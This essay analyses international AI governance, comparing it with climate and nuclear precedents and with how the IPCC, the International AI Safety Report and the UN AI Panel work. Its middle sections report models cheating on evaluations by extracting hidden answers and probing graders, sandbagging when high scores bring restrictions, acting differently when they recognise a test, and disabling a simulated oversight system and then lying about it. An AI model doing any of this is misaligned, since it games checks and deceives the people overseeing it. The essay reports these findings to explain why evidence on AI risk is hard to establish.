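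Evidence about what the two governments want is mixed. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Critics of a pause point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's ambition is not government policy. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate campaigners long saw China as a wrecker, and that it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. But China gained a great deal from selling those panels, and nobody has found a comparable way to profit from holding AI back.

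Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium, and their analysis suggests that two closely matched rivals are the most tempted to race. They see signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which suggests that the US government now takes the danger less seriously.

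The nuclear arms race is a reason not to rely on shared danger to produce cooperation. American and Soviet leaders knew by the 1950s that a nuclear war could destroy both countries, yet the world's stockpile kept growing until it reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. They agreed on useful limits, but for decades they feared each other more than they feared the weapons. The danger from AI is also less certain than the danger from a hydrogen bomb, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

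A crisis might provide such evidence, and Chatham House thinks durable cooperation may come only after one. The climate campaigner is doubtful because neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the floods in Pakistan in 2022 led to action in proportion to the damage. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did lead to agreements within a year, perhaps because it threatened the leaders of both superpowers personally and at the same time. An AI accident that hurt only a few companies would probably prompt a response more like the one to the floods.

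Binding limits on AI as a whole therefore seem unachievable for now. A narrower agreement to prevent loss of control over AI is more plausible, because each country could want it for its own sake. Shared science could also help more here than it has with climate change. Solid evidence that a kind of AI system can't be controlled would make winning the race less attractive to both sides, whereas more certainty about warming doesn't make emissions cheaper to cut.

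### Where ozone and arms control fit better

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better model for AI's supply chain than the climate treaties, because CFCs, like AI chips, came from only a few producers. Countries that control the chip supply could refuse to sell to countries outside an agreement, as the protocol's members did with CFCs. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but it does so to compete in AI. This gives China a reason to make its own chips, which weakens any later threat to withhold them.

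AI misuse can also resemble ozone depletion in that a country can benefit from acting alone. The United States protected its own people by cutting CFCs, and a government that stops its companies from offering detailed help with biological weapons likewise protects its people, even if other governments don't do the same. That protection disappears if another country publishes an equally capable model.

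Frontier AI lacks the kind of substitutes that *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts among the reasons for the protocol's success. Narrow AI systems can do some jobs well, such as screening eyes for disease, but they don't offer what governments and companies hope to get from frontier AI. Financial help would not persuade the two richest competitors to accept limits. Other countries might accept them in exchange for computing power and training, but McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, warns that spreading AI this way would make poorer countries more dependent on the companies that dominate the market.

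Arms control is the best comparison for the AI race. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The three governments wrote a treaty that covered what they could check and addressed radioactive fallout, a danger to their own people. An AI treaty on the same pattern would start with very large data centres and leave model behaviour for later.

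Arms control also offers a precedent for countries that don't lead in AI. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence in 2023. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) recounts this proposal but expects a patchwork of institutions with different members instead, because AI raises too many different issues for one body. The nuclear comparison is weakest once a model exists, because a thief can copy its weights onto a few disks without removing the original, whereas enriched uranium is hard to make and leaves traces that inspectors can find.

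## Can the risks of AI be established the way global warming was?

It is unclear whether researchers can produce evidence about AI's risks that would persuade rival countries to hold back. Climate scientists showed that humans are warming the planet by using nineteenth-century physics, long series of measurements, models they could test against events, and data their critics could check. AI researchers have at best a weak version of each.

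### How scientists established the warming

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall measured how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C, about twice today's best estimate. He predicted the effect from its cause, before anyone had noticed any warming caused by people.

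The measurements came later or took longer to accumulate. Thermometer readings allow scientists to estimate global temperature back to 1850. In 1958 Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, where the concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. The temperature record has flaws, because weather stations moved, cities grew around them and sailors changed how they sampled seawater. Scientists correct for these changes, and the corrections slightly reduce the estimated long-term warming.

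Climate models were then tested against observations that could have proved them wrong. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, a pattern that a brighter sun would not produce. Balloon and satellite measurements later showed this pattern. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA forecast that particles from the eruption would briefly cool the planet by about half a degree, and they did. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

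Sceptics could also redo the work. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who doubted the temperature record, rebuilt it with his team from public station data, partly with money from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. He found the same warming, and in 2012 he concluded that humans had caused almost all of it.

### METR's time horizon

AI's closest equivalent to the temperature record is the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR introduced in 2025. METR collected about 170 software and research tasks, from quick fixes to jobs that take days, and recorded how long skilled people needed for them. It then gave the tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

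The hours refer to how long people take to do the tasks, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Success also drops quickly on tasks longer than the horizon. Models with a horizon of two and a half hours succeeded on fewer than a quarter of four-hour tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

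The series starts in 2019 with horizons of a few seconds. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350. According to figures the UN AI Panel reproduces, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that.

In June 2026 the method reached its limit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored its attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its trial submissions to find out how the evaluators would check its work.

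| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 21 months of progress at one doubling every 4.6 months. The upper end of the middle range is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded the cheating attempts and then had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

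METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but METR used the trend to interpret a measurement that was supposed to extend the trend.

Longer tasks would help, but to time one person on a 270-hour task, METR would have to pay for almost seven weeks of work. The tasks also cover only software and research, and they involve less missing information and less coordination with other people than most jobs do.

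Other tests stop being useful even sooner. According to the UN AI Panel, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. Once every model scores nearly full marks, a test can't be used to rank them. Models may also have seen the answers during training. Epoch AI, a research group, combines about 40 tests into one index, much as climate scientists join overlapping temperature records. Its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But a point on the index has no physical meaning, so a minister can't tell from a 15-point rise what new things AI systems can do.

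### Patterns without a theory

AI development does have one regularity that resembles a physical law. When developers train a model with ten times as much computing power, its performance on standard measures improves by a predictable amount. These "scaling laws" have held while models grew about a million-fold, but Bengio and colleagues call them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and they could break down at sizes nobody has tried.

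The laws also predict technical measures, such as how well a model guesses the next word in a text, but not which skills it will gain, which is what people worried about danger need to know. For example, models got much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Arrhenius could calculate how much a given amount of gas would warm the planet, but nobody can calculate from a model's size whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack.

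Researchers can't yet establish the risks of AI by looking inside a finished model. A model may contain trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often can't trace which of them produced an answer. The methods they use to explain models rely on big simplifications and can mislead.

People can sometimes learn what something does without a theory of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked, because they could observe the same drug's effects in many patients. AI developers, however, replace their models every few months, so trials of one model are less reliable evidence about the next.

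### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, a problem climate scientists never had with the atmosphere. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people.

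A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. After the training, it took such actions in 0.4 per cent of test cases, down from 13 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement would disappear in real use.

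In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when the prompt stated that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. They define terms like "deception" by a model's outputs and their effects, without claiming that the model has experiences.

This makes good results hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. If tests find much less misbehaviour in future models, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Test scores alone can't show whether they have done that or become safer.

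### Evidence that companies hold and that ages quickly

OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to reports of incidents inside the company, which outsiders rarely get. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material, and its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

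Muller could rebuild the temperature record because the station data were public, but an AI sceptic can't do the same for a frontier model. Companies usually keep their training data private, and their internal systems are more capable than those they sell. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they expect the largest runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Researchers can study models with published weights, which helps with many questions, but only if those models are similar enough to the closed ones.

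Assessments of AI would also go out of date faster. The concentration of carbon dioxide rises by roughly 3 or 4 per cent during the five to seven years of an IPCC assessment. A quantity that doubles every 4.6 months, as in METR's trend, grows about 8,000-fold in five years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but at that rate the quantity would still grow sixfold between editions of a yearly report.

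Findings about AI capabilities can become outdated within months. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which used evidence published before December 2025, reported that the best systems succeeded on half of tasks lasting just over two hours. Four months after the report's publication, METR's lowest estimate of that task length for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours.

### What the two assessments agree on and what they leave open

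The report and the UN AI Panel's first assessment agree on most points. The table combines their findings.

| Subject | Broadly agreed | Open or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Fast gains in mathematics, coding and independent work, with failures on some simple tasks | Whether progress to 2030 will stall, continue or accelerate |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
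| Biological weapons | AI can help with information and laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop a novice |
| Work | AI speeds up many well-defined tasks | Effects on total jobs, wages and economic growth |
| Loss of control | Models evade oversight in some laboratory tests, and no method guarantees control of highly autonomous systems | How likely it is, and when |
| Safeguards | They fail too often, and tests before release predict real use poorly | Which laws and company rules work |

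The two groups differ in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control. Five months later the UN AI Panel wrote that there was growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management might lead to "catastrophic outcomes". These statements are compatible, since an agent can break a rule without being able to resist people who try to stop it.

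The agreement between the report and the panel is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, at least two other panel members advised on the report, and the panel cites the report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Comparing two climate models from different laboratories can provide a better check than comparing two reviews by overlapping groups.

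The panel describes its text as a broad consensus that doesn't commit any member to every point. The text also leaves out military uses of AI, because the General Assembly limited the panel's mandate to civilian matters. The panel therefore can't assess the military advantage that makes governments most reluctant to slow down.

### How far apart the experts are

For decades climate scientists agreed that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but gave a wide range for how much. A 1979 panel led by Jule Charney estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013 before narrowing it in 2021. Experts on AI disagree about far more than the size of its effects.

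Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of predicting events. Working with them, the OECD described four futures for 2030 that it judged plausible, ranging from systems much like those of 2025 to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work.

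Economic forecasts vary even more widely. In low estimates collected by the UN AI Panel, AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. Middle estimates put total output 5 to 7 per cent higher after a decade. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. In one large survey, most of the disagreement remained even when experts assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they differed on how the economy would absorb it, and better measurement of AI models wouldn't resolve that difference.

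Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Another group was asked a similar question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, and its combined forecast put the 50 per cent date at 2116. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

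Experts can also agree and be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report forecasts that gave AI a 50 per cent chance of solving 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2027 and 75 per cent of them by 2030. The UN AI Panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88 per cent in 2026. The forecasts and the score may not cover exactly the same problems, but progress seems to have come years earlier than forecast.

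### Acting early or waiting

Governments face an evidence dilemma. If they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late, but if they act early, they may lock in useless or harmful rules.

People who want early action stress that some mistakes cannot be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating can delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies knew. The three want the first rules to make companies produce and share evidence.

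Others worry about acting on a wrong prediction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do harm, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They prefer to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure. Two earlier cases give them some support. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

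Casper, Kapoor and Narayanan all contributed to the International AI Safety Report, so its writers could agree on the evidence without agreeing on what to do about it. Both camps do want companies to report incidents and give outside researchers more access. These measures are a small burden if the danger turns out to be small, and they provide evidence sooner if it turns out to be large.

Another compromise is a rule that applies only once a model passes a danger threshold. This avoids regulating hypothetical systems, but someone has to measure whether a model has passed the threshold. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself, even though METR had no reliable measurement of the model's time horizon.

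### Does the climate precedent help?

Defenders of early action often point out that climate science took decades to mature, and that governments signed the 1992 climate convention before it had. This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof before any agreement, because governments can promise to cooperate, set up reporting and fund research while scientists still disagree.

The climate precedent is of limited use for AI. In 1992 climate negotiators had a century of physics and 34 years of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa. They knew the cause of warming but could not yet see its effect clearly. AI researchers see new effects every month but have no accepted theory of what produces them, so they can't predict what comes next with the same confidence. The early climate treaty was also weak, but governments had decades to strengthen it. They will have less time with AI if its capabilities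 keep growing at anything like the recent rate.

### Which claims can researchers settle?

The claims grouped under "AI risk" need different kinds of evidence, so they cannot be proven as a whole. Some are already close to settled. Anyone with the right skills can confirm that an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, because the flaw is there to inspect. A demonstration like this proves that a model can do something, but failing to get a model to do it proves much less, since a better prompt or more computing power might succeed. Researchers can therefore settle claims about what present systems can do much more easily than claims that a system is safe.

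Investigators can also study incidents when companies keep and share records, as with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Single cases show that something can happen, but not how often. The harm from scams and fake sexual images is well documented, but systematic figures are scarce. Governments could collect such figures within a few years, as they do for road accidents.

Experiments can answer questions about how AI affects people. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice but worse in a later test. A tutor that gave guided hints raised practice results by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to test results. Similar trials could show how much AI helps novices with laboratory work, though researchers can't ethically let them finish a weapon. The effects on jobs will take longer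 to measure because economists need years of employment data.

Bengio and colleagues break the risk of losing control of future, more capable AI into three conditions: a system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have the access it needs to do damage. Researchers can study each condition separately. In one laboratory test, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. But researchers had set up the situation, and nobody knows how far such behaviour carries over to stronger models in ordinary use.

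Climate scientists could test their models against volcanic eruptions and ice ages before relying on their projections for 2100. AI researchers have no past superintelligence to test their ideas on, and only a disaster would settle whether the risk is real. Until then, they can only gather evidence that makes the risk more or less plausible, for instance by checking whether signs of evasion become more common as AI models grow and whether they persist after developers try to remove them. Even that requires researchers to solve the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

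## Which bodies assess AI, and how closely should they copy the IPCC?

Researchers can often show what today's AI systems do, but companies hold much of the evidence, and it goes out of date within months. Two international efforts, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel, now assess this evidence for governments. Their founders looked to the IPCC but left out its most unusual feature, which is that governments approve the text line by line. Experts disagree about whether that was wise and about much else in the design. The debate began with a plan that Canada and France made in 2018.

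### The panel that became a partnership

On 7 June 2018, the day before a summit of the G7 (a group of seven rich democracies), Canada and France called for an international study group on AI. They hoped it would become "a global point of reference" for research results and good practice, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They announced its mandate that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The group's name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, resembled the IPCC's.

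The mandate, published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, was very wide. The panel would write reports at its members' request, on subjects from scientific advances to geopolitics and cultural diversity. It would also "support and guide" the responsible adoption of AI, grounded in human rights, a role that IPCC authors try to avoid.

Every G7 country except the United States supported the plan. Lynne Parker, the American deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and would repeat work already being done at the OECD. France's digital minister, Cédric O, replied that Western countries needed common rules if they didn't want AI used to control their populations, as in China. American officials had some reason to be wary, since Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) recounts that Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the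 free-market American approach.

The United States dropped its refusal to join the panel in May 2020, apparently because officials feared that China would otherwise gain too much influence over it, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). By then the panel was called the Global Partnership on AI. Brookings attributes the new name to the Trump administration's wish to avoid any association with the IPCC and climate change. But Simonite's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020) had reported the name in January, when the United States was still refusing to join, so the founders may have changed it in the hope of winning the Americans over.

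The partnership started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members (listed in OECD, 2020), and the OECD provided its secretariat. Pouget and colleagues give 2018, the date of the plan.

The Global Partnership on AI had trouble from the start. Canada and France ran its expert groups through centres in Montreal and Paris, so the other members had little control over the work and little reason to feel responsible for it. Governments also found it almost impossible to fund a centre belonging to another government. The founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and staff kept leaving because the budget was uncertain. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

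The members also disagreed about what the partnership was for. Its experts expected to recommend policies, but the American government and several large European ones insisted that policy was their own job and that the experts should supply practical tools. Brookings thinks this confusion did the most damage, because it frustrated the experts and left the partnership with few useful results.

Membership still grew to 29, and in July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work. The combined group had 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024), but did not include China. The partnership's founders had copied the IPCC's ambition but not its plenary, the assembly where every member government has an equal say over report outlines and the budget.

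### How the International AI Safety Report works

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and supplies its secretariat. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had earlier co-chaired one of the Global Partnership's working groups. The full edition of January 2025 had 96 contributors, including a writing group that drafted the text and an advisory panel that commented on it. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the panel's members.

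Governments could choose anyone as an adviser. The advisers listed in the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues), include an official of the US Department of Commerce, the British government's chief scientific adviser and, for Spain, a researcher from an AI institute in Alicante. The writers, who came mostly from universities and research groups, decided the final text, so advisers could object to a sentence but couldn't remove it.

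The writers also use sources that haven't been peer-reviewed. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2024 and 2025 editions, explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that they judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly its authors describe their methods and limitations.

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio's team had decided that a year between editions was too long, so it published two short updates before then, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and one in November on safeguards.

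### How the UN AI Panel works

The General Assembly founded the panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote, through resolution 79/325. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets out the rules. A March 2025 draft had two layers, a committee of 40 people elected by the Assembly and a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Governments settled on one group of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity for three years.

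The Secretary-General published criteria, invited applications, and received more than 2,600. He then proposed 40 names to the Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or employer, and none could be UN staff. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The panel writes one summary report a year and can add briefs on particular topics. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is close to the IPCC's own wording. Governments can give their views when the co-chairs hold discussions with the General Assembly, up to twice a year, but they do not approve or edit the text.

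Negotiators disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so he knows the negotiations well but saw them from one side. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU's speaker stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said nobody should mistake their flexibility for giving up their priorities, such as help with building their own AI skills, according to the United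 Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Governments also left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments set the rules for how authors prepare reports, settle disagreements and declare interests. Oweke thinks the Assembly adopted a vague text because governments couldn't agree on a detailed one.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
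|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected Bureau of scientists chooses them | Britain commissioned the chair; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call; General Assembly appoints them |
| Approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers decide | The members decide |
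| Cycle | Five to seven years | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts, ways to cut emissions | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions | Mainly the British government | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Conflicts of interest | Authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Company staff may comment on drafts, but the writers decide | Candidates and members must declare interests; the first report did not publish them |

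### Should governments approve the text?

The argument for having governments approve an AI report is that oil exporters and threatened island states accepted the same IPCC findings at the International Court of Justice. But those governments have failed for years to agree when the next IPCC reports should appear. One country can hold up an IPCC summary, and the United States or China could do the same to an AI report that embarrassed its companies.

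Before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report, with governments deeply involved so that they would regard the findings as their own. Independent scientists would write a yearly report only on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues argued that putting both under one process would make the scientists slower and less independent.

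Bengio's team produces roughly the independent report they had in mind. The UN panel does not supply the other half of their plan, because its 40 experts, rather than governments, decide the text. Governments now have two independent assessments, both led by Bengio, but they have not jointly approved any findings on AI. They did agree to create the panel and appoint its members, but that is a weaker commitment, since a government that voted for a panel can still dismiss what it writes.

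Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A council of 40 states would approve the yearly report by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't reach consensus. A state that disagreed with a passage could record its dissent in a footnote, but would need the support of two-thirds of the council to change the passage. The researchers modelled this partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board of 35 states also votes on important matters by a two-thirds majority.

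With 40 members, 27 votes would pass a change, and no single state could block the report. A dissenting footnote would also name the country that objected. Readers of the summary from the IPCC's 2014 meeting could not see which governments had objected to the deleted charts.

The proposal has costs that Morse and colleagues say less about. IPCC authors can refuse a change that the evidence doesn't support, even if every government wants it. Under the Oxford rules, 27 states could overrule the experts. Fourteen states could also block a report, and if they included both leading AI powers, it is hard to see what approval by the rest would achieve. Most countries would have no seat, so they would have little more ownership than they have now.

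Oweke doesn't call for government approval. He argues that a panel without it has to earn its authority by making its procedures public, showing that it applies them independently, and representing different views in its reports. He warns that too much government involvement can destroy scientists' credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make their findings irrelevant.

Governments also keep some power over the UN panel, even though they can't strike sentences from its reports. The Assembly may decide on the panel's future during a review in its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, less than two years after it appointed the first members. It could let the panel lapse. Experts who know this may choose their words more carefully, and outsiders wouldn't be able to tell. Line-by-line approval at least leaves a record of which governments wanted which changes.

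### Speed and review

The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In those four months, its 40 members, who have other jobs and mostly meet online, had to agree on working methods, gather the evidence and write the report. The IPCC spent about four years on its last physical science report. Oweke notes that the panel's shorter briefs will receive even less scrutiny.

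A slow process would fail here because AI models improve faster than authors can write about them, as the previous editions of the Safety Report show. The UN system already has precedents for annual or quicker reports. Velasco and colleagues mention the International Resource Panel, a UN group on the use of natural resources, which finishes some of its reports in under a year.

Long review also does not guarantee accuracy. The IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers passed every round of review. Reviewers can check a short report more thoroughly, and its authors can correct it within a year. But a minister may act on an error in a yearly report before the authors correct it.

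Morse and colleagues proposed dividing the work to make it faster. Four groups of 15 to 20 experts would each publish a report and then an update six months later, and a central committee would build the annual report from them. The public could read the groups' texts as preliminary drafts before the committee had finished with them, so outsiders could find mistakes early. But the groups would have to write eight texts a year between them, alongside their members' full-time jobs. The Safety Report's approach of publishing a few short updates on whatever has changed most is less work for its writers.

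The UN's AI panel could easily improve by copying the IPCC's openness about review. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other researchers at Umeå University in Sweden want it to publish the evidence people submit, records of its discussions and its responses to expert feedback. Their critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), came out a week after the panel's report. Publishing comments takes some staff time, but far less than another round of review.

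### Whose evidence counts?

IPCC authors mostly assess peer-reviewed research. An AI panel that did the same would leave out company test results and many of the newest studies, and would largely describe models people no longer used.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but bases its claims about capabilities on benchmark scores and on forecasts such as the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They call this evidence "developer-produced and developer-adjacent". The doubling time is better described as developer-adjacent, because METR, which measures it, is not a developer, but its staff depend on companies for access to some models.

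The strongest part of the criticism is that the panel didn't explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence. It could make that correction without excluding anything. In public health, as Bommasani notes, experts score the strength of studies with a common system called GRADE before officials use them. The IPCC's confidence levels do something similar. For AI, a rating could also record who ran a test and whether anyone outside the company was able to repeat it. Tucker and colleagues also ask for calibrated language about confidence, so readers can tell a well-supported finding from a tentative one.

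Such ratings would show how much evidence is missing. Bommasani observes that one AI conference received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, yet researchers know very little about what people use the leading models for. Companies have that information, and a panel can point out that it is missing but has no power to make them share it.

### How much should one report cover?

Since 1955 a UN committee has assessed only the effects of radiation. It has 31 member states, receives money from the regular UN budget and has no power to set standards, but the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its findings when it writes safety rules. Velasco and colleagues say the committee has kept its scientific authority for nearly seventy years partly because it left regulation to others. The drawback is that it can't consider the benefits of nuclear technology or the cost of safety measures.

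The Safety Report is the nearest equivalent in AI. It covers a fairly clear question, what harm general-purpose AI might cause and how to respond, which makes it easier to read and check. But a government whose citizens have little access to AI may care more about getting it than about its dangers. The developing countries' statement in the General Assembly focused on education, health, digital economies and a fair share of the benefits.

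The UN panel therefore covers opportunities as well as risks. Morse and colleagues had argued for this on the same grounds and proposed separate groups for risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and development, so that many kinds of state would take an interest. This breadth need not cause confusion, since the IPCC also covers a huge subject but gives each of its working groups a distinct question. The Global Partnership was in a worse position because its subject was broad and its members disagreed about its purpose.

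A panel that covers many subjects has to decide which come first. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel's report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the inequality and scattered harms that existing systems cause. They say these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. They want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics. That seems a modest request, since readers can't otherwise tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because it had the most specialists on the panel.

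They also argue that by describing existing rules as unfit for frontier models, the panel may push states towards reckless intervention. Their example is an American export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Officials issued that order before the panel had published anything, so it is weak evidence of the panel's influence, though it does illustrate the kind of discretionary action the critics fear. They are right that a report on governance ought to examine laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms.

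### Experts with interests

People who build frontier models know things about the models that nobody else does, but they also earn their living from them. Oweke counts four people on the UN's 40-member panel whose main job is at a large American technology company, and adds that some of these companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from governments, but they widely agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies.

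Morse and colleagues proposed barring from the main committee anyone whom a company or government currently employs or pays significant consulting fees, though not former employees. Up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group, and a separate council of companies would comment on drafts. This would let the committee use these experts' knowledge without giving them a vote, but it might also leave the committee dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

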